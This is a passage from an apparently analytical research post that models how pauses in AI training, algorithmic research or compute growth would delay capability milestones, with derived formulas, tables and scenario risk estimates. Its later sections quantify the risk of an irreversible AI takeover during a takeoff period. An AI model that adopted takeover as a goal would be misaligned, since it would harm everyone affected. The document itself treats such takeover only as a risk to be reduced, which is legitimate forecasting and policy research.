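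As an extreme alternative, it describes a model in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. The recovered fraction would then depend on how long compute was frozen. Better algorithms might recover much of the progress lost in a short pause, but in a long one they would eventually outgrow the available compute and add nothing more until compute grew again. The formula's constant recovered fraction would therefore be too high for a long freeze.

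### Data and training after pretraining

"Algorithmic efficiency" is a broad term, which in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also includes better data and training techniques. A ban on algorithmic research would not necessarily stop a company from buying better data, so it might freeze less growth than the sixfold figure suggests. But better data does not account for all the gains. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment in the online debate about where the gains come from, compares families of models that each used one recipe at several sizes. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it finds that compute requirements fell more than tenfold without distillation or synthetic data.

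Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it is both a method and a use of compute. Kaplan's figures show how much it can contribute. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had the same pretraining loss, 0.279, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Yet their scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had nearly identical losses but scored 127 and 142.5. A pause that banned only larger pretraining runs would have left developers free to make most of these gains.

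Such gains may not continue at the same rate, however. Ho and colleagues find that frontier capability rose by about 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterward. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist dates the change to the arrival of reasoning models later that year and finds a similar doubling in Anthropic's models only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that each lab sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, a growth rate averaged over the whole period would be too low for a pause that began just before such a speedup and possibly too high for one that began after its benefits had run out.

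Some software work is counted as growth in compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that engineers must work hard to keep larger clusters of faster chips busy. If they succeed, training runs get bigger while the share of the chips' capacity in use stays the same, so outsiders see growth in compute and no progress in algorithms. A strict halt on research would stop this engineering too. New chips would still arrive, but developers might not be able to use them efficiently in a single large run, so a halt meant to freeze only algorithms would also slow the growth of usable compute.

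## Counting the training that was never done

The constant-growth formula has no term for the training that developers skip during a pause. It assumes that the best model at any time depends only on the spending, chips and algorithms available then. But developers often build on models they have already trained, and some forecasts make capability depend on all the training done so far. A pause reduces that total by an amount that depends on how one adds up training done at different times with algorithms of different quality.

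### Two ways to add up training

Suppose a lab trains a model with 100 units of compute and algorithms with an efficiency of 1. The next year it trains nothing, but its researchers triple algorithmic efficiency. What is the effective compute of the lab's model now?

The stock method multiplies all the compute the lab has ever used for training by the efficiency of its current algorithms, which gives 300. The flow method multiplies each unit of compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that used it. This total is still 100, because the lab has not yet used the better algorithms.

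The flow method better describes a lab that has stopped training, because a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) don't change when someone discovers a better way to train the next model.

When everything grows steadily, the choice hardly matters because both totals rise at the same rate. If training halts, the totals diverge because algorithms keep improving.

### What the forecasting models do

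*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will automate coding and then the rest of AI research. The model uses the stock method, multiplying accumulated training compute by current algorithmic efficiency. The same post describes two older models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, as multiplying software efficiency by training compute. That summary is fair, but the two models would respond differently to a halt.

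At each time step, the Full Takeoff Model multiplies current spending, price-performance and software efficiency, and the product determines how many tasks AI can automate. The model keeps no running total of past training. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, automating all cognitive tasks takes 10^36 effective FLOP, measured as FLOP used with 2020 algorithms.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists three activities in which AI then takes over those tasks: production of goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labor and effective compute. Their output determines how much chips and algorithms improve and how much money is available for the next time step. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending yields about five doublings of price-performance in hardware, but only 1.25 doublings of efficiency in software.

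The largest run in this model depends only on current inputs, so a halt that let those inputs keep growing would cause no lasting delay, as in the constant-growth formula.

*GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, also links AI development to automation and the wider economy. To maximize households' consumption over time, an imaginary planner decides each year how much to invest in chips and research and how to split computing capacity between training and running AI models. Rapid expansion is disproportionately expensive, partly because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build. Existing hardware loses about 30 percent of its capacity a year.

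GATE's rule for training is simple:

growth of the largest training run = effective compute devoted to training at that moment

In GATE, better software immediately raises the effective capacity of every chip in use, whereas better hardware affects only new chips. Neither changes the value of training already done, so GATE uses the flow method, despite its reputation. Epoch AI's *GATE: Modeling the trajectory of AI and automation* (2025) warns against treating the model's forecasts as precise predictions, and notes that the default settings immediately devote 20 percent of world output to AI development.

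The two methods can give totals that differ by more than a factor of three. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes a toy model in which a developer has just spent 100 days and 10^29 FLOP training an AI that can do all AI research. The developer then uses half its computing power to find better algorithms and half for further training. After 60 days, each new FLOP is worth four of the original ones, but the accumulated total has risen only to 1.6 × 10^29 effective FLOP, because most of the training used older algorithms. The stock method would multiply all 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP by four, giving 5.2 × 10^29.

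### A complete halt

The flow method gives a formula for the delay from a complete halt in training. The derivation assumes that budgets keep growing and chips and algorithms keep improving, each at its usual rate, and that developers resume training the old model when the halt ends.

Measure effective compute in multiples of the total on the day the halt begins, so that the total starts at 1. Without a halt it would reach 10^(gt) after t years, where g is the growth rate in orders of magnitude a year. A halt of length δ removes the training that would have raised the total from 1 to 10^(gδ). The missing amount is

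10^(gδ) − 1

When training resumes, developers have the same chips, budgets and algorithms as they would have had anyway. Each day they add exactly what they would have added without the halt, so the total stays below its old path by that missing amount:

E(t) = 10^(gt) − (10^(gδ) − 1)

A milestone due after u years requires 10^(gu). Setting E(t) equal to this gives

10^(gt) = 10^(gu) + 10^(gδ) − 1

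Dividing both sides by 10^(gu) and taking logarithms gives the net delay, D = t − u:

D = (1/g) × log10[1 + 10^(−gu) × (10^(gδ) − 1)]

During a one-year halt, at an assumed growth rate of one order of magnitude a year, the lab misses nine times as much effective training as it had done before the halt. But a milestone due one year after the halt began arrives only 0.28 years late, and one due after two years arrives 0.04 years late, or about two weeks. These delays, and all those that follow, are calculated from the formula.

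The delay shrinks because the missing amount is fixed while training keeps growing. Two years after the halt began, developers are adding about 230 units of effective compute a year, where one unit is the whole pre-halt total, so they can make up the missing nine units in two weeks. A frozen input, by contrast, lowers all later effective compute by a fixed ratio in the constant-growth formula, so the delay it causes does not shrink.

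Slower growth makes the skipped training matter for longer. If growth is half an order of magnitude a year, the average in Davidson's simplest estimate, the same one-year halt delays the two milestones by 0.45 and 0.17 years.

The length of the halt has little effect on the delay to anything due after it. For a milestone due on the day training resumes, the delay is always less than the doubling time of effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that limit is 0.30 years, or 3.6 months, whether the halt lasted one year or ten. The ten-year case mainly shows how strong the assumptions are, because investors would have to keep raising their training budgets, and researchers would have to keep finding better algorithms at the old pace, for a decade in which nobody trained a frontier model.

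### Freezing algorithms as well

Now suppose that the halt also stops algorithmic research. Let g_f again be the frozen part of growth. When training resumes, developers add effective compute more slowly than they otherwise would have, by a factor of 10^(g_f × δ). The milestone arrives when

1 + 10^(−g_f × δ) × (10^(gt) − 10^(gδ)) = 10^(gu)

Solving for t and subtracting u gives a delay with two parts:

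D = δ × g_f / g + (1/g) × log10[1 + 10^(−gu) × (10^((g − g_f) × δ) − 1)]

The first part is the constant-growth delay for a distant milestone, and it is permanent. The second part comes from the skipped training and fades for more distant milestones.

The table shows the net delay in years from a one-year halt, assuming effective compute normally grows tenfold a year. If algorithms supply half of that growth, which is close to the split that the historical estimates support, the halt delays a milestone one year away by 0.59 years and a milestone two years away by 0.51 years. For more distant milestones, the delay approaches the half-year that the constant-growth formula gives.

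| Milestone due after | Nothing frozen except training | Algorithms also frozen | All inputs frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 1 year | 0.28 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 2 years | 0.04 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 5 years | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Counting the skipped training adds between zero and one doubling time of effective compute to the delay given by the constant-growth formula. In this example, one doubling time is 3.6 months. The simpler formula is therefore good enough for milestones several years away, but for those due during the pause or soon after it, a few months may be a large part of the delay.

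The formula keeps g constant, but in the Full Takeoff Model and the AI Futures Model, stronger AI speeds up research. In those models, a halt that kept AI from improving would slow algorithmic progress even if no law restricted research.

### Where the stock method goes wrong

The stock method needs separate growth rates for compute and algorithms. If each contributes half an order of magnitude a year, the same one-year halt causes the following delays, in years.

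| Milestone due after | Stock method | Flow method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 6 months | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 1 year | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 2 years | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The mistake is obvious in the top row. Under the stock method, a capability due three months into the halt arrives after six months, when every training cluster is still idle and nobody has trained a model that has it. Even if the halt were permanent, capability would keep rising by half an order of magnitude a year under this method, so the longer a halt lasts, the more the method understates its effect.

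For milestones due a year or more after the halt began, the stock method overstates the halt's effect. It applies current efficiency to all past training, and therefore also to the training that never happened. By the flow method, the missed training stays at nine units of effective compute, whereas by the stock method it is worth about 22 units after two years, and that figure keeps growing as algorithms improve. The stock method understates the effect for capabilities due during the halt, which may be the ones that matter most to someone who wants more time for safety research.

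The stock method has some merit, since some improvements work on existing models. Forethought's examples are better prompting, better tool use and quantization, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely.

Developers can also let an existing model use more computation on each task. *GATE* assumes that one to two orders of magnitude of extra computation per task can replace about one order of magnitude of training. At the less favorable end of that range, a model trained with 10^30 FLOP could match one trained with 10^31 if it used 100 times as much computation per task. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, that gain would equal a year of progress during a halt, provided that developers had not already used it. But *GATE* cites evidence that most individual techniques can shift no more than one or two orders of magnitude of computation between training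 and use, and beyond that point a harder task requires a better-trained model.

### Starting again from scratch

The flow formula treats all frontier training as one continuous run. It assumes that developers stop training the model when the halt begins, resume when the halt ends, and use each new algorithm as soon as someone finds it. *GATE* makes the same simplification because training budgets grow so fast that the latest additions make up most of the total, and because developers already train models in stages, releasing early versions while they continue training.

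But a new architecture may force developers to discard the old model. If they restart from zero when the halt ends, and would not have had to restart otherwise, the old model no longer contributes its one unit. With nothing frozen, the formula becomes

D = (1/g) × log10[1 + 10^(g(δ − u))]

For the one-year halt, the delay to a milestone one year away rises from 0.28 to 0.30 years, and the delay to a milestone two years away is still about two weeks. With algorithms frozen, the delay to the milestone one year away rises from 0.59 to 0.62 years.

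Restarting adds little delay here because training has become so much more productive. According to Forethought, a leading model took about three months to train in early 2025. After a year of tenfold growth, a lab could repeat that run in nine days, if it could spread the work across enough chips. If every input had been frozen, the repeat would take the full three months. A capability only slightly beyond the old model would then be delayed most. If it was due three months into a one-year halt, it would arrive about 1.2 years late instead of one.

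The assumption that a half-finished run is already useful can matter more. Suppose developers train each model separately and release it only when its run is complete. At tenfold growth a year, the simplest model by Sevilla and colleagues limits worthwhile runs to about five months. A capability due on the day the halt ends would then arrive about five months late, when the first new model is finished, instead of 3.3 months late as in the continuous version. A capability due more than five months after the halt would not be late.

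If growth were slower, developers would gain less by waiting for better chips and algorithms, so longer training runs would make sense. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* calculates a maximum run length of 42.6 months when only hardware improves. Few developers would want to wait that long for a model, but the figure suggests that restarting could take much longer after a halt that left algorithms and budgets stagnant.

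The need to retrain matters most when algorithms improve much faster than they do now. Forethought compares two versions of a scenario in which AI has taken over AI research. Better algorithms strengthen the AI immediately in the first version, while in the second the developer has to keep training to benefit from them. With one set of assumptions, capabilities reach the model's mathematical limit after five months in the first version and 16 in the second. Part of the difference arises because the second developer uses half its compute for training instead of research. The 16-month figure also depends on the first AI having taken 100 days to train, and it falls to ten months if that training took 30 days.

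## Halting research while computing power keeps growing

In the formulas so far, algorithms either improve at a fixed rate or stop improving. In Gan's takeoff model, the speed of research depends on how much computing power researchers have and how capable their AI already is. A halt stops the research, but companies keep installing chips, so researchers resume with more computing power than before. This speeds up their research and makes up part of the lost time.

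### How fast capability rises

The model follows one developer through the takeoff period, the time from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in nearly every field. Capability, F, is an index that runs from 0 at the first of these milestones to 1 at the second. It rises at the speed

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is the developer's total compute, and x is the share used for capability research. The exponent ε is the research elasticity, the percentage rise in research speed from a one percent rise in research compute. φ(F) is the productivity of research at capability level F. In the scenario below, it rises with F because more capable AI speeds up the research that produces its successor.

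Capability research includes training stronger models and running the experiments that lead to better methods. A halt sets x to zero and stops all of it, so algorithms do not improve during the halt and only computing power, K, keeps growing.

| Input | Value in the scenario | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period without a halt | 18 months | Judgment from an example by the AI Futures Project |
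| Growth of total compute | Doubles every 6 months | Assumption |
| Research elasticity, ε | 0.5 | Assumption |
| Share of compute for capability research, x | One half | Assumption |
| Rise in research productivity, φ, over the period | Tenfold | Assumption |
| Overall speed of research | Whatever makes the period last 18 months | Fitted |

None of these numbers measures a real takeoff period. The AI Futures Project gave its 18-month figure "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed.

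### Deriving the delay

Gan defines research capacity as research compute raised to the power ε. If compute grows at rate G, research capacity grows at rate γ = ε × G. With ε = 0.5, quadrupling compute only doubles research capacity, so capacity doubles every 12 months while compute doubles every six.

Dividing the equation for capability by φ(F) separates it into two parts:

dF / φ(F) = (x × K)^ε dt

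The left side is the amount of research needed for a small step in capability, and the right side is the amount the developer does in a short time. Adding up the left side over all the steps to a milestone gives the total research the milestone requires. A halt changes when the developer does this research but not the total required.

Suppose the halt begins at t = 0, when research capacity is 1, and lasts for δ. Without it, the developer would reach the milestone at time u, having done this much research:

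(e^(γu) − 1) / γ

With the halt, research starts again only at δ. By a later time t the developer has done

(e^(γt) − e^(γδ)) / γ

The milestone arrives when the two amounts are equal:

e^(γt) = e^(γu) + e^(γδ) − 1

Subtracting u from t gives the net delay:

D = (1/γ) × ln[1 + e^(−γu) × (e^(γδ) − 1)]

This has the same form as the formula for accumulated training, with research capacity in place of effective compute.

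The delay depends only on the length of the halt, the remaining time and the growth rate of research capacity. It doesn't depend on the productivity term φ, which determines how much research each milestone requires, and therefore the date u, because that requirement is the same with and without the halt. If two takeoff periods are equally long, the halt delays the end of both by the same amount, even if AI speeds up research a hundredfold in one and not at all in the other, although the milestones along the way arrive at different times.

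As an example, take a 12-month halt at the start of the 18-month period. Since capacity doubles every 12 months, e^(γδ) is 2 and e^(γu) is 2^1.5, or 2.83. The equation becomes

e^(γt) = 2.83 + 2 − 1 = 3.83

Capacity takes 23.2 months to grow 3.83-fold, so the takeoff period ends 5.2 months late, as Gan also finds. The next table shows the formula's results for halts of different lengths, all beginning at the start of the period.

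| Length of halt (months) | Net delay to the end of the period (months) | Recovered time (months) | Recovered fraction | Time from restart to the end (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 61% | 14.4 |
| 12 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 56% | 11.2 |
| 24 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 48% | 6.5 |
| 36 | 21.6 | 14.4 | 40% | 3.6 |

Longer halts cause more delay per month. The first month of a halt delays the end by about a third of a month, while a 37th month would add about 0.8 of a month. Under constant growth, by contrast, the recovered fraction for a distant milestone does not depend on the pause's length.

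The fraction falls because a developer can never recover more than u, the 18 months that the remaining research would have taken without the halt. That research still takes some time however much compute has accumulated. After a 36-month halt, the developer has already recovered 14.4 of those 18 months.

For the same reason, a late halt causes a longer delay than an early one. If a 12-month halt begins at month 12, the extra compute can speed up only the remaining six months of research, and the calculated delay to the end of the takeoff period is about 9.3 months. If the halt begins at month 15, the calculated delay is about 10.6 months.

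### What the result depends on

The next table changes one assumption at a time, again for a 12-month halt at the start. Without a halt, the takeoff period would still last 18 months, except in the rows that change its length. All the delays are calculated.

| Assumption | Net delay (months) |
|---|---|
| Gan's scenario | 5.2 |
| Takeoff period of 9 months | 8.1 |
| Takeoff period of 36 months | 2.0 |
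| Research elasticity of 1 | 2.8 |
| Research elasticity of 0.25 | 7.6 |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold | 6.7 |
| Compute growth falls by half during the halt only | 8.4 |
| Compute stops growing during the halt | 12.0 |

How much a halt delays the end of takeoff depends heavily on how long takeoff would otherwise last, and the delay is greatest if takeoff would be fast. Forecasts of takeoff length differ widely. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's published forecasts have medians ranging from 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles ranging from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

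The 2.5-fold rate is Epoch AI's estimate for chip sales. Using it instead of a six-month doubling time adds about six weeks to the delay.

In the last row, the developer resumes with the same chips and models it had before the halt, so it follows its original path a year late and makes up none of the lost time. All of the recovery in this model comes from compute added during the halt. The model assumes that compute keeps growing, so it can't be used to predict whether companies would keep buying chips that they are not allowed to use for research.

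Unlike the constant-growth formula, the model has no jump in capabilities when the halt ends. Progress resumes from where it stopped and then runs faster than before, because the extra chips speed up research. A milestone just above the starting level therefore arrives a full 12 months late. In practice, a developer with four times as much compute could probably train a larger version of its old AI system fairly soon, so the model may overstate the delay to the nearest milestones.

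Second, the delay shrinks as milestones get more distant, even though the halt stops all algorithmic progress. For a milestone due five years after the start of a 12-month halt, the formula gives a delay of about two weeks. The constant-growth formula instead gives a permanent delay whenever a pause freezes algorithms, because it assumes they improve by a fixed percentage a year however many chips researchers have. In the takeoff model, a year's missed research is a fixed amount, and developers with exponentially growing research capacity eventually do that much in a few weeks. The assumption that research keeps speeding up with compute matters more for distant milestones, and it is harder to accept for five years than for 18 months.

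Growing compute also shortens the delay from a partial slowdown. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that a developer that cuts its research share from 50 to 25 percent finishes the takeoff period in 22.1 months instead of 18. This is only 23 percent longer, because the developer reaches the later stages with more total compute.

### Later milestones come closer together

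Since the net delay shrinks from one milestone to the next, the time between milestones must be shorter after a halt than on the full-speed path. The calculations below divide the capability index into quarters and compare the scenario's full-speed path with the path after a 12-month halt at the start.

| Part of the capability index | Time to cross it without a halt (months) | Time to cross it after the halt (months) | Net delay at the end of this part (months) |
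|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 11.0 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Second quarter | 4.1 | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| Third quarter | 1.9 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| Last quarter | 1.0 | 0.7 | 5.2 |

The developer reaches each level of capability later than it would have without the pause, and its research at that level is faster by the factor its research capacity has grown over the delay. Just after the restart, the delay is 12 months and research is twice as fast. By the end of the period, the delay is 5.2 months and research is about 1.35 times as fast.

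If research halts while computing power keeps growing, a pause that ends before a critical window opens makes the window shorter. With constant growth, such a pause leaves the window's length unchanged, so this result is worse for someone who wants a pause in order to prepare. After a 36-month halt, the developer crosses the entire takeoff period in 3.6 months instead of 18, and the second half of the index in about 24 days.

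A halt before the takeoff period can have a similar effect by changing the mix of compute and algorithms that developers use to reach the first milestone. More compute can make up for cruder algorithms, so if a halt holds algorithms back while companies keep buying chips, developers reach the milestone with more compute and cruder algorithms than they otherwise would have. This leaves more algorithmic improvements to find just when AI becomes able to look for them itself, and the larger stock of chips can run more copies of that AI. Raising training budgets early can shift the mix in the same direction, unless budgets would have reached their limit by then anyway.

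Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of the compute part of this effect, if the same research equation also holds before the takeoff period. If a 12-month halt begins a year before the first milestone is due, the takeoff period starts about 7.0 months late and ends about 2.8 months late, so it shrinks from 18 months to about 13.8. This calculation leaves out any extra room for better algorithms, which would shorten the period further.

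### Following the old path a year late

Developers do not have to use all the extra compute for capability research. Gan shows that a developer that starts τ months late can follow its original path exactly if it cuts its research share to make up for the growth of compute:

new share × K(τ + s) = old share × K(s)

Here s is the time since the developer started along the path. Gan calls this the replay identity. Compute quadruples in 12 months, so a developer that originally used half of its compute for research needs only one eighth of its compute a year later to do the same research at the same speed. Every milestone then arrives exactly 12 months late. A developer that starts two years late needs only one thirty-second.

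The developer still has as much research compute as under the original schedule, and it has seven eighths of its chips left for other uses. In one of Gan's policies, it devotes all its compute to safety research for a year, then uses one eighth for capability research and the rest for safety until the takeoff period ends. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 2 percent, but customers get no service for 30 months. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan fits the productivity figure to another judgment in the AI Futures Project's example, so the 2 percent illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

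If a government ends a one-year halt and lets companies return to their old research share, more than half of the delay is lost by the end of the period. The identity also shows that to keep all 12 months, the government would have to hold research compute to its original schedule, shifted one year later. The permitted amount could still double every six months.

### Whether the faster catch-up is more dangerous

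A pause with no safety benefit of its own could still change the risk, because it changes how long the world spends at each level of capability. Gan distinguishes two kinds of danger. State hazard comes from existing models and accumulates with every month spent at their level of capability. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger, unfamiliar model and accumulates with each gain in capability. The scenario starts from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a full-speed takeoff period carries a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and divides the danger equally between the two kinds.

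To isolate the effect of timing, Gan supposes that safety research achieves nothing. Under this assumption, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The world spends an extra year with a relatively safe model, which adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazards added up over the whole period). It later spends less time with each of the more dangerous models, which subtracts 0.20.

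The result reverses for late pauses. By month 12.8, the model developers hold during the pause is dangerous enough for the two effects to cancel. A pause that begins at month 15 raises the probability of catastrophe by 7.7 points. On these assumptions, a late pause delays the end of the takeoff period more than an early one, but also makes the period riskier.

The benefit of the early pause depends on the assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed. If a developer moves twice as fast, the hazard per month doubles but lasts half as long, so catching up faster does not raise the total step hazard for a given gain in capability. That assumption rules out much of what people fear from an overhang. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists explosive advances after a pause ends as one way it could backfire.

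To include this worry in the model, suppose that the monthly hazard from advancing rises with the square of speed, and that the danger at full speed without a pause is the same as before at every level of capability. The faster catch-up after a 12-month pause at the start then adds about 0.29 to the cumulative hazard, which outweighs the net saving of 0.17. The pause therefore raises the probability of catastrophe by about 2.7 percentage points instead of lowering it by 4.7. Nobody knows which relation between speed and danger is closer to the truth, so it is uncertain whether a pause would raise or lower the risk if safety research achieves nothing.

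Productive safety research affects the outcome far more than either assumption about speed does. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause that begins at month 1.5 and moves capability researchers' compute to safety leaves a 20 percent probability of catastrophe, even though the developer returns to its full research share afterward.

A pause might also do more good if it starts later. Bostrom expects safety work to advance fastest once researchers have the actual system to study, and under many of his assumptions he favors moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years. Gan tests a version of this with a 12-month pause, after which development follows the path it would have taken without one. Pausing at once is still best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. The best start moves to month 9.2 only if, in addition, half of what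 researchers learn early on loses its value for later models. Even then, waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe only to 27 percent, from 30 percent with an immediate pause.

### A rival's shrinking distance

The growth of compute during a pause also matters for the gap between countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, with the leader's methods accounting for about 81 percent of its progress at first. If the leader stopped and the follower did not, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes.

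If both countries pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but the follower's chips keep accumulating, so it could close the gap faster if it secretly resumed research. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The catch-up time would fall faster if the follower relied entirely on its own research, because in this model more compute does not speed up copying from the leader.

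The halt formula applies directly to a pause between two equal countries. A secret program running at full speed would need 18 months to cross the takeoff period if it began at the start of the pause, 11.2 months if it began after one year, and 6.5 months if it began after two. The longer the pause lasts, the less time there is to detect and answer a violation, even though neither country's models have improved.

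Gan estimates how long such an agreement could last by calculating when the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country. With illustrative national payoffs, the limit is 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. These limits depend on the payoffs chosen, unlike the catch-up times.

They also depend on what a cheater gains by catching up. In the same scenario, if the follower resumes research at the start of a 36-month pause and the leader waits until the end, the follower overtakes the leader's frozen models. But at the same capability level and on the same date, the follower's research runs at 13 percent of the leader's pace. The leader restarts at month 36 and still completes the takeoff period first, at month 39.6. The shrinking catch-up time therefore threatens the agreement only if a temporary lead is valuable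 in itself, for example because a country could use it before either side reaches the final milestone.

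## When a halt also slows algorithmic progress

Researchers develop better algorithms by running experiments, which require chips. They test a new training method by training models with it, often starting with small ones. Experiments took an estimated 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A law that froze the supply of chips without restricting research, such as a data center moratorium, might therefore slow algorithmic progress too.

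The constant-growth formula leaves out this effect unless someone adds it to the frozen share by hand. Gan's halt is the reverse case, in which research stops while chips accumulate.

### The research law

Most models of AI research adapt an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = R / A^β

A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort. The divisor, A^β, represents the difficulty of further progress, which rises as algorithms improve because researchers find the easy improvements first. If β is 1, doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the effort needed for the next one percent gain.

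Steady progress therefore requires growing effort. If effort grows at a constant rate, algorithmic growth settles at that rate divided by β. Suppose also that compute is the only input to research, and that 1% more compute raises effort by ε%, where ε is the research elasticity. Algorithms then grow at ε/β times the growth rate of compute. If compute never grows again, algorithmic growth falls toward zero.

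Algorithmic progress slows gradually. With constant effort, A^β rises by the same amount, β × R, every year. If algorithmic progress was 3.5-fold a year before the halt, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, and β is 1, then after one year of frozen compute algorithms are 2.25 times as efficient as at the start instead of 3.5 times. After two years they are 3.5 times as efficient instead of 12 times, and after five years they are 7 times as efficient instead of 525 times.

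The same law gives the net delay. Let training compute normally grow at rate c and algorithms at rate a, both in natural logarithms, and write h for β × a, the normal growth rate of research effort. Compute stops growing for δ years and then grows again at its old rate from where it stopped. At a later time t, training compute has grown for only t − δ years, and

A^β = hδ + e^(h(t − δ))

The second term is the old path, δ years late. The first is the research that developers did during the freeze. A milestone due after u years arrives when

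c(t − δ) + (1/β) × ln[hδ + e^(h(t − δ))] = (c + a) × u

This has to be solved numerically. The table gives the calculated delays, in years, for a one-year freeze when compute normally grows 3.9-fold a year, algorithms normally improve 3.5-fold a year, and β is assumed to be 1.

| Milestone due after | Algorithms keep their old growth rate | Algorithms follow the research law |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.52 | 0.75 |
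| 1 year | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| 2 years | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| 5 years | 0.52 | 1.00 |

If algorithmic progress depends only on compute, a compute freeze delays distant milestones by almost its full length, even though researchers keep working. After a one-year freeze, compute and research effort resume their old growth paths a year late. The year of research done at the frozen level offsets less of this delay as effort grows.

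Algorithmic progress depends on human labor as well as compute. In one rough breakdown made with the AI Futures Model, experiment compute accounts for about 70 percent of the growth in research effort and human labor accounts for the rest. If labor kept growing during the freeze, the delay to a distant milestone would be about ten months instead of twelve.

### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

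Whitfill and colleagues base their forecasts of AI agents' time horizons on the research law. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons by comparing agents' success on software tasks with the time skilled people need to complete them.

The derivation starts by making the horizon a function of effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute. If γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from one percent more effective compute, then

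growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Next, the research law replaces the growth of A with ε/β times the growth of experiment compute. Finally, training and experiments are assumed to take constant shares of a developer's research compute, so that both grow at the same rate:

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + ε/β) × growth of compute

Between 2019 and 2025, horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, which implies that γ was constant. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of horizons.

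To test whether γ is constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because the models in each family used nearly the same algorithms. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. Across the 30 data points, a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within groups, or 95 percent after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute. The line flattened somewhat at the top. The researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

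The test also provides no evidence that algorithms improve in proportion to experiment compute, which is the step that matters most for a pause. It checks only how horizons respond to training compute when algorithms are fixed. The paper assumes the proportional relationship, and acknowledges that this assumption is contestable and rules out runaway progress from software alone.

The forecast four-year delay for month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability, from 2029 to 2033, assumes that compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. If γ falls with scale, as the flattening suggests, the delays are much longer, with week-long tasks slipping by seven years instead of two. Adding human researchers to the research law makes little difference. If staff growth is unaffected, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. By the same arithmetic,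 stopping compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 90 percent.

Horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month doubling time behind these forecasts. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports METR's revised doubling times as 196 days for 2019–2025 and 131 days since 2023. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that the old trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026, but METR already put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. If horizons double every 131 days from that point, they will reach one working month, taken as 167 hours, in mid-2027.

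Under strict proportionality, compute growth would have had to speed up by about half to produce this acceleration, but the slower growth of chip sales since 2023 suggests that it slowed down. Something besides total compute must have helped, and reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate. *METR Time Horizons*, which puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. Such a slowdown would be consistent with a temporary departure from the equation.

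The measurements are also getting weaker as horizons lengthen. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure." Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a slope estimated on one part of the scale may not hold on another. The projected slowdown starts around 2028, so there are no data yet to test the forecast delay itself.

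### Cutting compute tenfold

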